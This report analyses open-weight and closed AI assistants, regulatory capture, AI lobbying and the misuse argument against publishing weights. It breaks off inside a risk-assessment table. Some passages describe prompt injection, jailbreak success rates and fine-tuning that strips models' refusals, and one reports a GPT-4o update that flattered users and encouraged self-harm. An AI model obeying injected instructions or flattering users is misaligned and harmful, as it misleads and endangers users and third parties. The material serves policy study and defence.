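# Closed and open AI products: how developers' safety and privacy claims shape regulation

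## What "open", "closed" and "safer" mean for an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks that people give it in ordinary language. The companies that build assistants try to influence the rules for them by publishing policy papers, answering government consultations and lobbying legislators. They often argue that one kind of assistant is safer or more private than another. They usually compare "closed" products, which stay on the maker's computers, with "open" ones, which anyone may download and change. Whether the argument holds depends on which part of the product is open and which kind of safety the company means.

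### Weights, models and assistants

Most AI assistants are built on a large language model. To make one, a developer runs a training program over an enormous body of text, and the program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it by fine-tuning, a much cheaper round of further training on new examples. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another.

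A hosted assistant runs on a provider's servers, which receive the user's words. The model is only one part of it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), describe how such a system handles a question. Filters check the question first. The model then responds to it using a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the provider wrote and that users normally never see. Further filters may check the answer, and the provider logs the exchange. A person who downloads the weights gets the model and any tendency to refuse requests that its developer trained into it, but not the filters or the logging. Basdevant, François and colleagues, in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), therefore distinguish open models from open systems and treat safety measures as a property of the system.

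An agent is an assistant that acts on its own in other programs. Its software sends the model a task and a description of the current state, and the model returns a next step. The software carries out that step in the user's email, files or browser and sends back the result, repeating this loop until the task is finished. Agents raise their own security questions because they need access to accounts and files that a chatbot can do without.

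Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. One example is Muse Glimmer, a small model for consumer hardware that Meta released in August 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives its origin as Muse Spark, a larger Meta model. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* reports that training began with "logit distillation", in which the small model learns to match the probabilities the large one assigns to each possible next piece of text. An outsider who can only send questions to a hosted model generally has to train on its finished answers instead. American and Chinese developers are in dispute over doing this without the owner's permission.

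### Degrees and layers of openness

Basdevant and colleagues found examples of researchers treating openness as a yes-or-no matter, as a score and as a gradient. Nobel and colleagues reject the yes-or-no version. They divide an AI system into eight components and argue that each has its own degree of openness. The components are computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application, and the people who build the system.

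Their survey of leading models supports this. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published the weights of its R1 model and the code for running it, but kept the training data and training code private. Nvidia released more for Nemotron-4, including its training code and part of its data. Anthropic disclosed none of the items in the survey's table for Claude 4. It does publish Claude's system prompts, which the table doesn't cover, while OpenAI and Google keep theirs secret. No developer in the table, open or closed, published ongoing records of how its model behaves in use.

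Downloadable models also differ in their licences. Meta let people download its older Llama models, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence, and everyone had to accept a list of prohibited uses. Muse Glimmer was released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with few conditions. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Such conditions may do little to restrain users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's terms prohibited this.

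"Open source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight", though companies and officials often use the two as synonyms. In software, open source means anyone can inspect, rebuild and redistribute the whole program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, wants open-source AI to include information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked supplied this information. Critics call the looser use of the label "openwashing". The label can bring legal as well as reputational benefits, since the EU's AI Act, as Nobel and colleagues read it, favours certain models with openly licensed weights without requiring their makers to disclose the training data.

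Researchers disagree about how much components other than the weights matter. Özcan and colleagues put the weights at the centre of governance because a person needs them to repurpose a model. Nobel and colleagues criticise policymakers for looking at little else. The answer seems to depend on the risk. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals needs the weights, and published documentation is no substitute. But a patient who wonders who will read her questions about an illness needs to know whose servers the assistant runs on and what the operator keeps, and she can't learn either from whether the weights are public.

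Openness can also differ between layers of a product, since the model and the agent software can be open or closed independently of each other. A programmer can build an open-source agent that calls a closed model, but Nobel and colleagues note that the agent then inherits the model's limits on transparency and user control. A company can also build a closed app on top of an open-weight model.

The operating system of the computer or phone sits below both. In the familiar sense of "open", anyone may read and change the code of Linux, while Microsoft keeps the code of Windows private. On phones, "open" can also mean that the maker of the operating system lets other companies' assistants do what its own assistant can do, such as read the screen, send a message or wake at a spoken word. Google publishes the core code of Android, but an Android phone can still reserve such functions for Google's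 assistant.

### One model, four ways of using it

DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 on terms that let anyone use it commercially, modify it and train other models on its outputs, so copies of such a model can end up in very different places.

DeepSeek's own app sends the user's words to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek can read them, and so can any authority that can legally compel the company to hand them over. DeepSeek can also filter requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can withdraw the app at any time, and the operator of an app store can stop distributing it.

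If an American cloud company instead downloads the weights and offers the model from its own data centre, users' words go to that company, and DeepSeek receives nothing unless the company passes it on. The company decides which filters to add and which customers to cut off. It can also stop offering the model, though customers can look for another host or download a copy. The weights still contain whatever DeepSeek trained the model to say, avoid or get wrong.

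A bank or hospital might run the model on its own server, so that only the organisation sees the data. This privacy is a large part of the appeal; Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that businesses like to keep proprietary data on systems they control. But nobody outside the organisation can block misuse or withdraw the downloaded copy. If an employee fine-tunes the model to stop it refusing requests, neither DeepSeek nor a cloud company will notice. The organisation also takes over the work that a provider would have done, including fixing faults.

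In the last arrangement, an open-source agent on the user's laptop uses the model. Who sees the data depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the laptop, the text stays there, except for what the agent sends to websites and mail services. If the agent calls a hosted copy, the host receives the user's instructions and any emails and documents the agent has read, which may be far more than the user would have typed into a chat window. The user sets the agent's permissions and is the main check on misuse. A model host, if there is one, can refuse requests, and a mail service can suspend an account. The volunteers or company behind the agent can stop issuing updates, but installed copies will keep working.

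A government that removes DeepSeek's app from app stores stops one flow of data to China, but doesn't stop other copies of the model from running. A ban on the weights would affect the cloud company and the hospital running those copies, even though neither sends data to China.

### Five meanings of "safer"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2026 that open-weight models carry risks because it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to them or "monitor their usage" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). "Safer" here means harder to misuse. The danger comes from the user, who may want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the people at risk are third parties. A provider can defend against such a user with trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account suspensions. Downloaded weights come with only the trained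 refusals, which Hedlin notes users can often remove easily.

Privacy concerns the risk to users that others, including the provider, could read their words and files. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), published on the site where most open-weight developers post their models, recommends the model for "deploying locally for privacy". Makers of closed models also compete on privacy. *AI进化速递* (高, 2026), a daily news digest from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI began testing a "private inference" service for companies' data in November 2026.

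An assistant can protect privacy by keeping its user's data on the user's own machine and still be easy to attack. The typical attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Muse Glimmer can run entirely on its owner's machine, yet Meta itself reported that attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time on one prompt-injection test, according to DataNorth. Running a model locally therefore does not protect it against prompt injection. The figure alone does not show that open models are worse than closed ones, which face the same attack.

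Some people use "safer" to mean that the developer stays in control of the product and can correct faults, watch for unexpected behaviour and shut the model down. Hedlin says open-weight models lack a "kill switch". Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. But developer control may not benefit every customer. A hospital that depends on a hosted assistant may see the provider's power to change or withdraw it overnight as a risk.

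People who want an assistant free from a foreign government's influence may worry about data that the government could demand from the provider, or about what a developer has trained into the weights under pressure from its government. Hosting a Chinese model in America addresses the worry about data but doesn't change how the model was trained. What counts as foreign also depends on where the user is, since an American assistant is a foreign product in Berlin. Some similar-sounding arguments are about the balance of power between states, which an American business can't address through its choice of assistant. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, says the primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression, and adds that whether those models have open weights is irrelevant.

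The table shows how the five meanings apply to four products for an American user. Its entries are based on who holds each product's weights and data, not on test results.

| Product | Hard to misuse | Private | Secure against attackers | Under its developer's control | Free of foreign influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American closed model, hosted | Fairly: filters, monitoring, bans | Provider can read the data | Depends on the provider | Yes | Yes (no, for a European) |
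| Chinese open-weight model in its developer's app | Fairly, if the developer enforces its rules | Developer can read the data | Depends on the developer | Yes | No |
| The same model on a company's own server | Poor: no outside check | Good | Depends on the company's staff | No | Data yes, training no |
| The same model, run locally in an open-source agent | Poor: little outside check | Good, apart from services the agent contacts | Exposed to prompt injection | No | Data mostly, training no |

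### What the main companies sell in late 2026

These differences matter commercially because each large company's products fall in particular rows of that table. Anthropic sells access to Claude and had released no open-weight model when Masnick (2026) criticised its position in late July in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. In his post, Amodei calls open-weight models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities.

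OpenAI's business is also mostly closed. Its listed releases for autumn 2026 include GPT-6 in ChatGPT and GPT-6.1 Sol, which it sells through its API. But in August 2025 it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2 according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI trained them with methods similar to those it used for its proprietary o4-mini. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private and releases those of the smaller Gemma models. In August 2026, Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* compared Meta's new release with other models, including Gemma 4.

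Meta has shifted between open and closed releases the most. Raschka noted that in August, Muse Spark was available only through Meta's API. In October, Meta launched a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Patience (2026) remarks in the analyst newsletter *Patience on AI* that Meta earns nothing directly from either model.

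Nvidia mainly sells chips, and its customers can include both the makers of closed models and people who run open models at home. It promoted Muse Glimmer as a way to run agents on Nvidia hardware, and in November it released the weights of an image-generating model.

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Hedlin's list in September 2026 consisted of GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Meta calls Muse Spark Open, released a month later, the most capable American open-weight model. In the general ranking for 1 September that Mozilla reproduced, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

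## How a company's account of risk can become a rule

A company that sells a closed assistant has good reason to talk about misuse, because it can offer filters and account bans that a downloaded model lacks, while a company that gives its model away has good reason to talk about privacy. Both may be truthful, but an official who hears mainly from one of them may write a rule that guards against one danger and ignores the other. The social science concepts of framing and regulatory capture help explain how this happens and when it is a problem.

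### Framing

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can contain a definition of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage during the Cold War, which treated civil wars abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and recommended American support for the other side.

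Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show how much the choice of description matters. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When participants read how many people would be saved, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it when they read how many would die, which for the certain option was 400.

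Both descriptions in the experiment were accurate, and rival accounts of AI can be too. A developer has no control over a copy of a model that someone has downloaded. This means that nobody can recall the copy, and also that a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to anyone. An official who hears only that the model can't be recalled will probably look for ways to control releases. Entman thinks that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, since most people don't think of the missing alternative themselves. But finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influenced anyone, because a senator who repeats a company's phrase may already have held the view.

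### Capture and ordinary influence

The modern theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who attacked the idea that governments regulate only to correct market failures. In a 1971 article, Stigler argued that industry seeks out regulation, and that regulation as a rule "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although scholars now identify the article with that idea.

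Later writers found the thesis too sweeping. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. In the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a rule may do good on balance and still favour large firms. For example, American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established firms can bear the cost far better than small ones.

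Definitions of capture still vary. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as any process through which special interests affect what the state does. That is broad enough to include a charity's letter that improves a bill. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use a narrower definition, which requires that the policy outcome go against the public interest and that industry influence caused it. This excludes bad rules that officials devised without industry influence, as well as good rules that a company lobbied for, however much the company earns from them. The definition also covers companies that get rules weakened or blocked, whereas Stigler's followers mostly had in mind rules that keep competitors out.

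Under this definition, lobbying is only an attempt at influence, which may fail or may succeed without harming the public. It is also not capture when a company gives officials knowledge they lack, though the two are hard to separate in practice. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials with experience of fighting cybercrime. The staffer said the former officials gave Congress "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company.

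Sincerity doesn't settle the matter, because neither condition depends on motive. A rule can do more harm than good even if the executives who obtained it truly feared the technology, and it can save lives even if they were cynical. Public accusations of capture still tend to be about motive. In 2025, for example, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of capture. Accusers can have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose complaints about capture serve their own ends, such as Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI.

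### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that some companies feared he and his colleagues would get rid of costly rules. Yandle explains why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of American laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists, members of a Protestant denomination that disapproves of drinking, campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day.

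Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) makes the stronger claim that social regulation lasts only when both groups want it. The moral campaigners give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the firms that profit supply money and political effort. Neither group can usually succeed alone. Their goals still differ, though. Baptists might welcome a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales, so they pay close attention to the details of the law.

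Yandle's best illustration is the American clean-air law of 1977. It required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that cleans the exhaust gas, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states also welcomed it, because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the west. A limit on emissions would have let each plant choose the cheapest way to comply. Yandle therefore looks for signs that firms have shaped a rule, such as a required technology, stricter standards for newcomers and "grandfather" clauses that exempt existing producers.

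These clues also apply to AI. A legislature could require developers to monitor every user. A company with a hosted assistant may already do this, but nobody can do it for a downloaded model. The legislature could instead limit how much a model may help with a dangerous task and let developers decide how to meet that limit. Even the second rule might burden open developers more, since they can't rely on filters that run on their own servers, but it would leave them free to look for another method.

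In AI, one organisation often makes both the Baptist's moral case and the bootlegger's commercial one. Yandle noticed something similar in climate politics, where the bootleggers began to appear "in Baptist costumes". A company that publishes research on the dangers of AI and sells a model with safeguards makes both cases. So does a chipmaker that defends everyone's freedom to run models at home. Which moral case succeeds may depend on who governs, since *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) finds that the winning arguments can vary dramatically from one administration to the next.

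Yandle's theory explains why a rule attracts support, but it can't show whether the rule is good, since the Baptists may be right about the harm. The theory is also easy to apply after the fact. Yandle remarks that once people know it, they see pairs of bootleggers and Baptists everywhere, so finding a pair proves little.

### What experts said about AI policy

Companies exert most of their influence out of public view, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who had observed it. They held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics or researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with think tanks in the EU and Britain. The team approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time. Each interviewee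 saw a list of ways companies might influence policy, could add others, and said which mattered most for AI. Two of the researchers then classified the answers independently.

The table gives the results for nine of the study's fifteen channels.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
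| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' regard for experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists or pay for coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians and staff | 4 |
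| Procedural obstruction | Stall the work of officials or standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Flood officials with comments | 1 |

Agenda-setting, the experts' most common answer, is largely the same thing as framing. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. Experts disagreed about the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and companies. Some saw no major issue yet, and others expected one as soon as there were rules to interpret.

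Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two were doubtful. One said that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, so they weren't trying to protect a market. That reason no longer holds. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. The other thought legal barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions. But a rival can adapt an open-weight model without paying for the original training run, so a company might still gain from a rule that restricts such models.

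The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. The sample was small and not random. The study covered only corporate influence on American policy for general-purpose AI, and it left out ways that influence might help the public. No government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules of this kind at the time, so the experts had little to say about enforcement.

The experts also disagreed about what the rules should achieve. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they said that regulation should prevent harm, but they named 14 different goals in all, including innovation, competitiveness and privacy. This makes the public-interest condition hard to apply. People who care most about preventing catastrophe and people who care most about access to technology may disagree about whether the same restriction on open-weight models is capture.

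Wei and colleagues offer some preliminary remedies. Governments and civil society groups need more technical staff of their own, and researchers and auditors need funding and computing power that don't come from industry. Outsiders should have a say before officials draft a law, because one European think-tank executive argued that its basic shape is fixed by the time drafting begins. Reporting requirements would let officials check what companies tell them, and stricter conflict-of-interest reviews would slow the movement of staff between government and industry. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would be enough.

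### From claim to rule

The process usually begins when a company names a risk. A British expert told Wei and colleagues that companies hold workshops for policymakers to shape which harms get attention. An AI ethics researcher complained that military, police and surveillance uses had been ignored because of the attention to generated text and images.

National security is one of the most effective subjects for turning a company's account of risk into a rule. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google sent the US government comments on its planned AI strategy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's description of a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. Abiri, a law professor, argues that companies and governments use such language to justify a "Regulation Sacrifice", the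 belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. The case for this sacrifice includes all four of Entman's functions. The problem is a Chinese lead, the cause is regulation that slows American companies, the moral judgement is that restraint is unpatriotic, and the remedy is fewer rules.

According to Abiri, the argument depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead will last, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that going faster makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three, noting against the first that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence that leads are short, though it won't persuade someone who thinks that even a few months' lead could be decisive. The rivalry with China can also support new restrictions, such as those on exports of advanced chips,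 just as well as it supports deregulation.

After naming a risk, the company supplies evidence about it, often with an advantage over officials. A provider of a hosted assistant holds the logs and internal test results, and can choose which to show. Interviewees gave Wei and colleagues the example of GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than about earlier models. Claims about an open-weight model's abilities are easier to check, because any laboratory can download the model and test it. But the developer has no logs of what people do with their own copies, so neither it nor its critics can easily prove how common misuse is.

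The company then proposes a remedy, often one that it has already adopted. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about how it would test and protect more powerful models, and several developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that announcements like these essentially set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer saw a commercial advantage in this, because a large company whose existing practices become law avoids new compliance costs while its competitors have to catch up. The practices may still be sound, and officials may reasonably prefer a safeguard that somebody has already shown to be workable.

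Finally, the remedy has to enter an official document. In a bill, a few words can decide which companies the law covers. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how Cédric O, a former senior French official who had co-founded the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. They also described attempts by industry to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models, so makers of open products also try to shape the wording of laws. The remedy can also enter a technical standard, which regulators may later adopt. Large companies can afford to send engineers to the committees that write these standards. An official warning is easier still to obtain because no legislature has to vote on it, and a cautious bank may forbid its staff to use a product because an agency has called it risky.

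A proposal can fail at any of these steps. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters warned that America would lose the AI race to China without the moratorium, but it didn't become law.

### What companies spend

American companies must disclose their spending on federal lobbying. Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying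 spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports.

Spending rose again in the third quarter. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined total of about $7.5 million for the same three companies, 61% more than a year earlier. Its second-quarter total must have been about $6 million, well above the sum of The Next Web's figures, so the two counts aren't comparable. According to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. Presumably not all of that was for lobbying on AI, since Meta also runs social networks.

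Election donations are larger. AI companies, their leaders and investors have given over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on such spending. The donors don't form a single bloc, since some AI companies favour more oversight than others.

These sums show how hard companies are trying to influence regulation, but not what they asked for. Public statements can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Written submissions, draft clauses and records of meetings are better evidence of their requests.

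### Four questions for judging a case

Four questions follow from the definition of capture:

1. Did the company ask for this?
2. Did the outcome match the request?
3. Would it have happened anyway?
4. Does it cost the public more than it protects?

The first three questions concern influence. A close match between a company's request and the outcome suggests that the company had some effect, but officials may have reached the same view independently or listened to somebody else. It helps to look at what officials were planning before the company spoke and who else wanted the same thing. The fourth question is about the public interest, and evidence about lobbying cannot answer it.

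Suppose a company that sells a closed assistant to hospitals tells a state legislature that locally run assistants are leaking patients' records. It sends a draft clause that would require every hospital to connect its assistant to a monitoring service, which only this company offers. Nobody else has proposed the idea, but the legislature copies the clause into law. A year later, state auditors find that the local assistants had leaked nothing, while hackers have stolen records from the monitoring service. This is capture, even if the company's executives believed their own warning, because the legislature adopted a rule that only the company had sought, and the rule raised hospitals' costs and weakened patients' privacy.

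In a harder hypothetical case, a developer of closed models reports that a new open-weight model helps novices make a dangerous pathogen. It asks for a law that requires developers to test for this ability before release and lets them publish a model's weights only if it scores below a threshold. A government laboratory repeats the tests and finds a real but smaller effect. Biosecurity researchers have already spent two years calling for compulsory tests. The legislature adopts the tests and the company's threshold, but also orders outside audits of closed models, which the company opposed. A university then cancels the release of a model that medical researchers had hoped to use.

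The company got most of what it wanted and something it didn't want. The researchers' campaign would probably have led to the tests anyway, but the threshold, which stopped the university, might not have been adopted. Judging the threshold requires estimating how much the model adds to what a novice could already learn from textbooks, search engines and older models, and how much medicine lost. People who agree on those estimates may still disagree about how much research to give up for a small reduction in the chance of an epidemic. If the laboratory concludes that a looser threshold would have been just as safe, and early drafts show that legislators took the number from the company, then the threshold is regulatory capture but the testing requirement is not. If the laboratory finds that the threshold prevents enough harm to justify the lost research, the law isn't capture, even though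 the company gains from it.

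## The argument that closed models are harder to misuse

The best-known safety argument for closed models is about misuse, for example by a criminal who asks an assistant to help break into a company's network. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer of a hosted model can guard it against misuse, monitor how people use it and withdraw it.
2. Nobody can do these things once the weights are public.
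3. Publishing weights therefore leads to serious harm that would not have happened otherwise.
4. So open release deserves stricter treatment than hosted access.

OpenAI made an early form of the argument in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and the argument is now mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

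The most prominent supporters of this argument today sell closed models. Amodei made it in his July 2026 post on open weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach the state of the art. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, makes attackers significantly more capable.

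These companies would gain from restrictions on open competitors, but Z.ai accepts much of the argument too. It wrote a set of safety guidelines with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, called *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It says that a level of dangerous capability tolerable in a hosted model may be too high for an open-weight one. This is a notable concession from a company that publishes its weights, although companies sometimes adopt voluntary standards to head off stricter laws.

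### Guardrails

Downloaded weights come with no guardrails except trained refusals, and in leading open-weight models these are weak even before anyone tampers with them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but SaferAI's result also suggests that the refusals are weak.

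Training a model to refuse more often would help only a little. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can undo current safety training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Most users couldn't do this themselves, but one skilled team can modify a model and publish the result for everyone else.

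Hosted models have better guardrails, but these also fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, finds that developers have made their safeguards harder to bypass but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can weaken its refusals. AI companies' own investigations have found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyberattacks. A provider that discovers an attacker on its own service can at least close the account.

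The weights of closed models might also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief could remove the safeguards from a model more capable than any the public can download.

The first premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. A provider can make misuse harder and more likely to be noticed, but can't prevent it.

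### What a developer loses by publishing weights

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If testers found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model released later that year, OpenAI could offer a corrected version but couldn't make anyone use it. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

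The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, and it can't ensure that generated images and text are labelled, because users can remove the labels.

The second premise is slightly too strong, because other organisations keep some control. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a dangerous model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual users. A cloud company that hosts open models knows which ones its customers run and could help the developer watch for abuse. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. None of this stops a determined group that already has a copy and the computers to run it.

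Researchers are looking for safeguards that still work after a model is published. The most promising is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues say this can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

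Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering. It has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, although one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It is less promising against hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A user can also give a filtered model the missing information, for example by letting it search a collection of documents.

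A second approach is to train the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove, or to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning has tended to hide this knowledge instead of erasing it, and researchers have broken the best methods with little effort. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them difficult.

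Developers can also attack their own model before they publish it to find out how dangerous it could become if misused. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that even maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such tests protect the public only if the developer is prepared to cancel a release when the results show serious danger.

Developers can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company gave selected security organisations access first and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's tests suggest the safeguards remained weak. A delay can give defenders some warning, but the developer loses control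 of the model once it releases the weights.

Researchers are developing hidden marks and "fingerprints" that would let investigators trace a modified model to its source. These would mainly help after an attack, and they are harder to preserve when the user controls the weights.

### Whether open release adds harm

The third premise is the hardest to test because a criminal may use an open-weight model in an attack he could have carried out with a search engine, older software or a hosted assistant. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what closed models, older open models and existing tools already allow.

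Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for doing this. The table gives their two worked examples as of February 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
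| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping software already existed |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, and companies reward people who report flaws | Social media platforms can take images down |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known successful use of open models by attackers | Many real cases, and non-experts can now make the images easily |
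| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Difficult, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
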